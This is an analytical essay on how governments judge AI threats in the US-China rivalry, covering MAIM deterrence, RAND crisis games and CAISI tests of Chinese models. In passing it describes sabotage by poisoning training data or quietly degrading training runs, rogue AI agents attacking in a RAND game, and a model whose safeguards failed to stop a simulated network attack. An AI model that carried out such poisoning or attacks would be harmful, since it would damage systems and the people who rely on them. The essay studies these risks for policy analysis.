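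The mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction gave the Bush administration a public case for war, and Iraqi exiles who supplied some of the false reports gained help in removing Saddam Hussein. Saddam also had a reason to leave the question open, because he wanted Iran to fear him. In 2005, a presidential commission reported that it had found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' judgments, but said their working environment had discouraged skepticism. The analysts' error may therefore have been mostly honest, even if politicians had a motive to repeat it with more certainty than the evidence allowed.

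The analysts were also correcting for an older mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American intelligence had believed. The failure to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, was a second and much more public mistake.

### When each error is likelier

Blame can shift an honest forecast without any change in the evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks that a rival will have between 200 and 1,000 missiles, with every number equally likely. (The numbers are invented.) If each missile too many brings as much blame as each missile too few, the safest forecast is 600. If each missed missile brings four times as much blame as each imaginary one, the safest forecast is 840, which has an 80 percent chance of being high enough. If a scandal over exaggeration then reverses the blame, it falls to 360. In general, the safest forecast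 is the number with a

u / (u + o)

chance of being high enough, where u is the blame for each missile missed and o is the blame for each one imagined.

The swings in forecasts after public failures fit this reasoning. American analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. In August 1950, a year after the test, they estimated that Moscow had 25 bombs when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. Sputnik led to predictions of a missile gap, which led to a decade of low forecasts, which in turn led to the alarms of the 1970s.

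The alternating errors could also have arisen, even if nobody felt embarrassed, because forecasters assumed that recent trends would continue. That assumption makes forecasts too low before a buildup and too high before a slowdown. The Soviet ICBM force stayed at 209 launchers for about two years before its great expansion, and military spending slowed in 1976 after years of growth. This explanation accounts less well for why the forecasts stayed low in the late 1960s, when satellites could detect hundreds of new silos.

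Budget and treaty interests can bias threat estimates in either direction. High estimates help people who want a new weapon or oppose a treaty, as well as companies that cite China when lobbying over AI today, while low estimates help people who want to save money or protect a treaty. In 1969, while official forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were still too low, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was publicly overstating what one of those missiles could do. His office got the CIA director to delete a passage from an estimate. The deleted passage said that Moscow would not find it feasible to attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

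A treaty can also make forecasting easier by limiting what a rival may build. Aspin predicted in 1980 that American estimates would get worse if the SALT II treaty failed. Garthoff confirms that forecasts ran far above the actual numbers after the Senate did not ratify the treaty, although the overestimates had begun two years earlier.

High estimates of a rival's strength do not always lead to large responses. The main example in Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* is McNamara's decision against a full missile defense of American cities, which he thought the Soviet Union could overwhelm by building more missiles. British ministers who overestimated the German air force had also treated its supposed strength as a reason for caution. A leader who wants to avoid acting may therefore welcome an exaggerated threat if it makes resistance seem hopeless.

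Familiarity also affects forecasts, mainly by shaping what analysts expect a rival to want. American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons and assumed that Soviet planners did too. Soviet planners were at least as concerned about the American and allied forces near their borders, so the Soviet Union built far more medium-range weapons than American planners expected. Unfamiliar weapons could still cause alarm, however. Team B warned of Soviet particle beams that could destroy missiles in flight, but the Soviet Union never deployed such weapons. Analysts are more likely to miss a program that makes little sense by their own country's priorities and to exaggerate one that resembles an attack they already fear.

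### What nobody can count afterward

Wohlstetter could score his forecasts because analysts could count missile silos in satellite images and everybody agreed on what a silo was. Scoring became harder as the arguments moved from the number of missiles to their accuracy. The agencies did not discover until about 1983 that they had overestimated the missiles' accuracy. Garthoff thinks the disputes over what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war still cannot be fully settled.

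AI capability has no agreed unit. Analysts can count a rival's chips and data centers, but those counts can mislead, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. A forecast that Chinese models will stay a year behind American ones may be right on one test and wrong on another. Without a measure chosen in advance, people who disagreed about the size of the threat can all claim afterward that they were right.

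## Analysis and crisis games on AI rivalry

No government has yet had to decide whether to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, so forecasts cannot be checked against real cases. Strategists have argued about what governments would do, and RAND has run simulated crises to see what officials and experts recommend.

### The case for mutual sabotage

The best-known forecast comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They predict that governments will disable any AI project that seems about to give a rival dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction (MAD).

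Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with AI that does AI research. Suppose a lab builds a system that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They call this process an "intelligence recursion". A country that kept control of it might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and one that lost control might endanger everyone. Other governments would fear for their survival either way, so they would step in before the project finished.

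States would have many ways to sabotage a rival's AI program. Insiders could tamper with training data, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. Attacks on cooling systems or power plants would be more visible, and missiles would be the last resort before a wider conflict. Building a large data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the data center would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

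Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists and needs no treaty. In their words, "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation".

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a government has to detect the project, conclude that it could be decisive, and then act. Willfully ignorant leaders would fail at the second step. They would have the satellite pictures but decide that they show a cloud service, or a real project that will not change much. The racing government also has to believe that its rival will act, and leaders who want to race have a reason to treat warnings as a bluff. Wishful thinking by either government could therefore make deterrence fail.

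RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the rivalry formally. Its simplest model is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. The United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In this kind of game, both governments know the payoffs. A leader who has come to believe that AGI will change little sees different payoffs and may find nothing worth sabotaging.

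### Three premises and their odds

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney divides the forecast into three premises and estimates how likely each one is. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity, he assumes the United States is ahead and China is the possible saboteur.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | One reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence |
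| If so, China's attacks delay US development by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25 percent, which Delaney calls the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. That figure seems too low on his own definitions. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, and the third premise only adds an American retreat. The calculation also leaves out deterrence by threat alone. If Washington slowed down because it expected sabotage, China would have no need to attack and the second premise would be false.

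These are one analyst's judgments, but the final figure depends heavily on what China believes. It would rise to 36 percent if China were certain to accept the first premise, and fall to about 13 percent if the chance of that were halved.

Chinese doubts about language models may be entirely honest, but they may also be convenient. Delaney notes that China has fewer AI chips, so it might work on designs that need less computing power and then be surprised by an American superintelligence. A country short of chips has a reason to want to believe that enormous numbers of chips are not the way to superintelligence. That would satisfy the second question of the three-part test but not the third, since nothing Delaney describes shows Chinese experts treating the evidence unequally.

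He also thinks espionage would only partly help China, because spies can report what an American lab has built, but predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder. China could therefore have accurate information about the program and still badly misjudge its importance.

### Steps too small to trigger a response

No particular day marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival, whereas a nuclear strike is a distinct event. Delaney points out that the United States could enlarge its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time and never give China a clear occasion to intervene. Such gradual growth would be an example of what Roberta Wohlstetter called a slow Pearl Harbor.

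In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They say sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing its successors without human help. David Abecassis, one of their critics, had objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

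Their second answer is that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they would meet a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. Delaney gives the similar example that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and the uncertainty makes it more careful.

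Both examples concern the state thinking of crossing the line. Vagueness affects the responding state differently, because its leaders can decide at every step that the line is still some way off. An attack on a power grid causes blackouts that nobody can overlook, whereas the share of a lab's research that AI performs could climb from 60 percent to 90 percent over a year, with each month looking much like the last. A precise line would help, though leaders could then wait until their rival crossed it, as in the SALT II dispute.

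Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that when verbal warnings fail, early and limited sabotage can show a rival what will not be tolerated. This is plausible, and it would spare both sides a sudden escalation to missile strikes. However, leaders would still have to be willing to act first on uncertain evidence.

### What a rival can see

The August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks and Khoja credit to Jason Ross Arnold, concentrates on the step before belief. It identifies four obstacles to observation:

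- Chips and data centers are fairly easy to count, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies or inspectors can report it.
- At least a dozen US labs are developing frontier models, some at several sites, so there is a lot to watch.
- Spying on a rival's progress closely resembles stealing its technology, and could raise tensions for that reason.

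A government in an AI race might also spread disinformation that makes its program look less advanced than it is. This has an advantage over bluffing because the other side's leaders would like to believe it. Germany had the same advantage when it understated the Bismarck's tonnage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without their proposals, and that they recommend inspections and other forms of transparency to improve visibility. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a policy but a weaker defense of MAIM as a forecast, since a government that cannot see a project will not sabotage it.

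They also expect poor visibility to push governments toward attacking early or by mistake, but the Cold War and interwar cases suggest that it can just as easily support inaction. Arnold's critique does not explore this possibility. It accepts that no rational state would let a rival take global dominance, so it treats the failure to respond as a detection problem.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

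RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) quickly replied to *Superintelligence Strategy* in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a threat of sabotage may give a racing country little reason to stop, because it loses its program whether it stops or its rival wrecks the program. Fred Iklé had made the same objection to responses that merely cancel a treaty violator's gain.

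The objection is strong but incomplete, because a country that races also spends money it could have saved. Let V be the value of a finished program, K the amount spent on it and s the chance that a rival destroys it. Racing pays on average when

(1 − s) × V > K

With invented values of 100 for V and 30 for K, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 70 percent. Suppose the racing government used Delaney's 42 percent as its estimate of s. This favors the deterrent, because Delaney was estimating a delay, not the loss of the program. Even so, the government's expected gain would be 58, which is more than K, and it would carry on. Anything that makes the rival less likely to believe the evidence lowers s further.

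Hendrycks and Khoja say that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which raises K in the formula. They add that a country that hardened its program and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and make a tougher response easier to justify.

A country that sabotages a rival's AI program also takes risks. Cyberattacks between rivals are already routine, but Delaney notes that missile strikes on another country's civilian data centers are far outside accepted behavior. China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation for hitting American soil. Rehman and colleagues also warned that a government might attack prematurely because of bad intelligence. A leader who would have to order the attack would be greatly relieved to conclude that the rival's program is not really dangerous.

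### Informed analysts and reluctant leaders

Several critics, including Delaney, have suggested that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on it. They say that many American national security analysts already understand the argument about superintelligence, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts do not.

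They are probably right about the analysts. But in earlier cases of inaction, such as the certifications for Pakistan, the specialists usually had the facts. Agencies that collect intelligence and prepare cyberweapons give a leader the means to act, but the leader can still ask for another study or choose not to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison is fair, but nuclear explosions helped change norms in that case, and AI has no equivalent event.

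Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, wrote a broader typology in July 2025 of how governments might respond to a rival that seems about to win. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarizes the typology, which focuses on preventive action and draws on earlier shifts in power and on nuclear proliferation. Mueller argues that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is.

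This second effect is a form of caution, though it is the closest the summary comes to describing denial. Caution becomes willful ignorance if leaders keep themselves uncertain, for example by not ordering the assessment that would settle the matter. In either case, the government appears from outside to be waiting for better evidence.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives further reasons why a government might understand the race and still not act against its rival. China's leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and expect to use it better. Sabotage would then damage the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI. Either view would lead them to say that an American lead does not matter much, and they could believe this without deceiving themselves.

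### Beliefs that make an attack more likely

Zachary Burdette and Demelash argue in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that governments will be more tempted to go to war over AGI if their leaders believe it will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is greatest if leaders also expect rapid change and think that the first country to develop and adopt AGI will keep its lead. Jack Clark (2025) quotes this argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

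Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI: irresistible military and cyber weapons, near-perfect defenses against nuclear attack, explosive growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A leader who expects all four has a much stronger motive for a preventive attack than one who expects only faster growth.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. He writes that most people would call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he does not think that settles the matter. If the framework is right, persuading leaders to take AGI seriously could also make them more willing to start a war over it.

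### When disbelief keeps the peace

An example with invented numbers shows when disbelief would help. Suppose a country will lose 100 if a rival's program turns out to be decisive. Attacking the program stops it four times out of five but brings a loss of 40, mostly from the risk of war. Let b be the chance that the program is decisive. The expected loss is 100b without an attack and 40 + 20b with one, so attacking lowers the expected loss only if b is above 0.5.

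If b is really 0.3 but alarmed advisers have convinced the leader that it is 0.6, the leader attacks and the country's expected loss is 46 instead of 30. A leader who had dismissed AGI as hype would not have attacked. If b is really 0.7, the dismissive leader does nothing and the country's expected loss is 70, when an attack would have reduced it to 54. A leader with an accurate estimate does as well as the dismissive one in the first case and better in the second.

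On these figures, disbelief protects a country only against exaggeration. But the figures leave out the harm a war would do to everyone else. If that harm came to another 50 and the leader counted it, attacking would never be worthwhile, even if the program were certain to be decisive. Since leaders usually give foreigners' losses little weight, a dismissive leader could be better for the world than one who judges the threat accurately. This is the strongest case for leaving leaders in doubt, but it holds only if war is very destructive and the attacker ignores much of the destruction.

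One government's doubts about AGI do not restrain its rival. If Washington thought AGI unimportant while Beijing thought it decisive, American leaders would see no reason to strike or to expect a strike. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government may feel compelled to attack first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. The rival's doubts about its own program would not reassure that government.

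Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which each side is unsure what the other can do. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give both sides similar expectations. Brundage considers speed a hazard because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, keeping leaders poorly informed would prolong the period in which they are most likely to misjudge each other.

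Advisers can also lower the risk of attack without hiding anything. James Fearon argues that AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact, and that turning AGI into military power would require complex political and organizational changes in a country's defense industry, giving rivals time to respond. A leader persuaded by this would believe less in a decisive military advantage and be less inclined to attack, and could still pay attention to new evidence. But nobody can be sure Fearon is right, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite.

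The example also assumes that leaders can only attack or do nothing. Other proposals would let them take a rival's program seriously and respond less violently. Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A government with such options loses less by accepting an alarming report, and so has less reason to avoid one. However, a leader who has dismissed AGI is unlikely to fund these options.

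### RAND's simulated crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to showing how people would behave. The players act as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the meeting. The players work out what a crisis means for the country, hear options from their staffs and recommend a course of action.

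Rich Girven reports that RAND ran 52 of these sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours, so there were roughly 13 players per session on average. RAND has continued to run them, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts its total at hundreds of simulations.

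The Two Moonshots scenario is the most relevant to willful ignorance. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. The players first received US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted direct government support.

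The players had reason to doubt both pieces of news. A government can set a 12-month deadline that its engineers cannot meet, and a company that wants public support has an incentive to claim success. Players recognized that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be better at finding out. Their doubts led them to ask for more information, whereas someone who wanted to avoid the problem would more likely have asked for less.

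The players generally did not favor doing nothing, either. They debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some thought the government could give AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures respond to a Chinese program without confronting China, and many people in Washington might want them anyway. The players' willingness to adopt them is therefore weak evidence that they would have accepted a response they disliked.

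Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. The size of the advantage players expected affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China or speed up the United States. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

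This pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's framework, in which beliefs about AGI determine how attractive drastic action looks. The influence may partly run the other way, from policy preferences to beliefs. Players who arrived favoring a hard line on China had a reason to decide that being first was decisive, and those who wanted an agreement had a reason to stress the dangers that both countries share. An observer of the discussion cannot tell these two explanations apart.

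It is also hard to say whether anyone overreacted. A rushed response is an overreaction only if the threat was smaller or slower than it appeared, and the players had to recommend a policy before they could know whether it was. They disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. In a real crisis, a leader who wanted to wait could use the same disagreement to justify waiting.

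RAND's other published games begin with events that are much harder to deny. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) describe four runs in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) report on ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists dealt with a pandemic started by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Officials can argue about who or what caused a disaster, but they cannot easily dismiss it as a cloud service, so these scenarios test crisis management more than willingness to believe a warning.

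A separate group of academics has been running a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that six years of play have supported fears that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But the game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it is better evidence of how people behave once they are competing than of whether governments would recognize a race.

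### Playing without political costs

Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises lack most of the pressures that produce willful ignorance. The players did not approve the chip exports that helped the Chinese program, and they have no election to win, summit to protect or budget to cut to pay for the response. They can also recommend a policy that risks war without facing its consequences.

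The organizers also make it almost impossible for players to avoid the evidence. They choose the intelligence reports, give them to the players and allow two hours to discuss them. A real leader may never receive the report, or may leave it unread for a month. The games therefore provide little information about how often officials avoid evidence.

Crisis games are more useful as a measure of honest disagreement. The Two Moonshots players had the same reports and little to lose, yet they disagreed about what AGI was, how much time they had and whether being first would matter. Real officials who disagree about those questions may also be doing so honestly. To accuse a government of denial, a historian would need evidence beyond doubts that disinterested people also had.

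RAND could adapt the format to test for motivated disbelief directly. In a random half of the runs, the player acting as commerce secretary would have approved years of chip sales to China, and in the other half a predecessor would have. Everyone would receive the same ambiguous report and could ask for a follow-up investigation. If the secretaries who had approved the sales asked for one less often, the likely reason would be their stake in that decision, as in Mayraz's experiment with buyers and sellers.

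Six runs would be too few. If all three groups with a compromised secretary declined the investigation and all three others ordered it, the result could still be chance. A split that clean, in one direction or the other, would occur one time in ten even if the role made no difference. Fifty-two runs of a single scenario would give a much clearer answer, but RAND spread its first 52 runs over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each.

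## How Washington and Beijing have read each other's AI

Unlike the players in RAND's crisis games, officials in Washington and Beijing had chips to sell and a summit to protect in 2025 and 2026. They talked about AI constantly, but their internal estimates remain secret, so the record is mostly what they chose to make public.

### What Washington could have known before DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. Some officials said they were surprised, although evidence of DeepSeek's capabilities had been public for weeks. The company had released V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight model, so anyone, including an intelligence agency, could download and run it. The research firm SemiAnalysis later compared leading models on a scale that sets the best result of each period at 100. V3 averaged 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged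 95.5.

R1 was close to the best American models, but not unusually so for an open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between a proprietary model first reaching each major open model's score and the open model's weights becoming public. The gap was 130 days for R1 and only 71 for Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had released the previous July. In January, for the first time, a Chinese company had come so close, cheaply and despite American limits on chip sales. Officials who had relied on those limits had the most to lose by noticing this earlier, but they had only a few weeks to do so, during a change of government.

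Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had canceled it the day R1 came out. People easily accept alarming evidence about a rival when it supports something they already want to do.

### American tests of Chinese models

The new administration sought information about Chinese AI. Its AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to test Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Howard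 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His statement did not mention the finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Its method treats models as students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

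σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. On CAISI's points scale, a lead of 200 triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own selection of tests implied a gap of only two months. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results, and two of the nine were not public, which made them hard to train for. V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition, where GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting software in other programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones.

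CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to use than comparable American models on five of seven tests, though in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. It would probably have left this out if its purpose were to reassure its superiors.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never reached the most serious level of attack on 41 flaws in browser software, while the strongest American models reached it on 20 of them on average. But K3 completed a simulated attack on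 a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder notes that K3's weak hacking results are consistent with this. The accusation may well be true, but it is also comforting because it attributes a rival's progress to American work, as spy stories did after the first Soviet atomic test.

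Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within three points of the leader on one widely used index in October. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that no open-weight model had scored so well relative to the frontier before. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January.

| Source of the estimate | Model | Gap behind the best American models |
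|---|---|---|
| Raschka, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, as of May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

All these figures leave out models that labs in either country keep private.

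### Chips and the finish line

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Transformer, its officials later came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever reached it first would gain a lasting advantage. Trump's officials also spoke of a race but disagreed about what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to build its own chips.

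The administration also eased its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Nvidia, which called the controls "misguided", gained most directly. But it could argue against them whether China was far behind, which makes selling it chips look harmless, or close behind, which suggests that the controls have failed. Supporters of the controls can also cite either a large gap, as a sign that the controls work, or a small one, as a reason to tighten them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls, which would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

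The argument over chips therefore depends less on the size of the gap than on whether AGI would be decisive. Selling China the means to build AGI is reckless if it would be, but ordinary trade if AI is more like electricity. Krishnan's claim that AGI was not imminent removed the main objection to a policy his administration favored. He therefore had a strong motive to deny the importance of a Chinese program, though this does not show that the motive led him to his view.

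### The China threat as a sales pitch

AI companies have for years had a motive to play up China's AI efforts. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was only a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI already had a $249 million defense contract, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's second inauguration, telling him that America "must win the AI war".

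More often, companies cited China to avoid regulation. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Transformer's writer relies on a paper they co-wrote that is critical of the industry, and the publication's main funder also supported think tanks that favored chip controls. However, the advertisements and filings are public.

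A company can exaggerate a threat for money and still fear it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, as arguing that US labs would not lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. Such competition comes from models that are nearly as good as the US labs' own and much cheaper. It is not evidence that a rival state is close to superintelligence, although a lobbyist can easily present it that way.

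### Trump on AI risk, September to November 2026

On September 14, President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He had more alarming advice available from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking allies. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the alliance warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, not years.

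Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new name and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

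On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, Reuters reported, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg quoted him on November 19 as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The next day he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) sets that remark beside a much less specific Chinese record of their meeting.

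These remarks are about the dangers of AI in general, and none is an estimate of what China is building. The condition he attached to guardrails suggests he took Chinese competition seriously throughout, and a president who considers runaway AI a hoax can still want to know whose models are better.

His view of the danger could nevertheless affect what American agencies look for. If he thinks only of competition, he has reason to ask about Chinese chips, prices and test scores, but little reason to ask whether a Chinese lab has lost control of a system or handed its research over to AI. Analysts would then follow the program closely without investigating its most dangerous parts. The new name adds a small difficulty, because if every chatbot is "super intelligence", officials need another word for the threshold they might have to act on. A task force under the head of national intelligence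 could correct these priorities, but its creation does not show that it has done so.

### Beijing's plans

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" but does not commit to one. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a threshold that changes everything.

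A government that expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage within a few years would probably do more than plan for AI adoption. Beijing could be preparing a stronger response in secret, but a serious attempt at AGI would require enormous computing power, and it has made no concerted move to centralize China's. Chinese private spending is also comparatively small. The developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

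Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different emphasis to both the constraints on Chinese industry and Beijing's policy. Not all company leaders share the government's caution. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. According to jacquesthibs, by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

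### Chinese doubts about language models

Several of China's leading scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, think an AGI would have to interact with the physical world through some kind of body. If they are right, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a method that won't produce AGI, and Beijing has less to fear from their data centers.

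Yang Jianlei's article in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a forum in the Communist Party journal Hongqi Wengao on what people need as AI grows stronger, shows why such doubts are hard to judge. Yang wrote that AI is neither "digital life" nor all-powerful, and warned that believing otherwise could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang also admitted that China depends on others for high-end training chips and that Western researchers made most of the main breakthroughs, and recommended a path that relies less on the Western method of piling up computing power and electricity.

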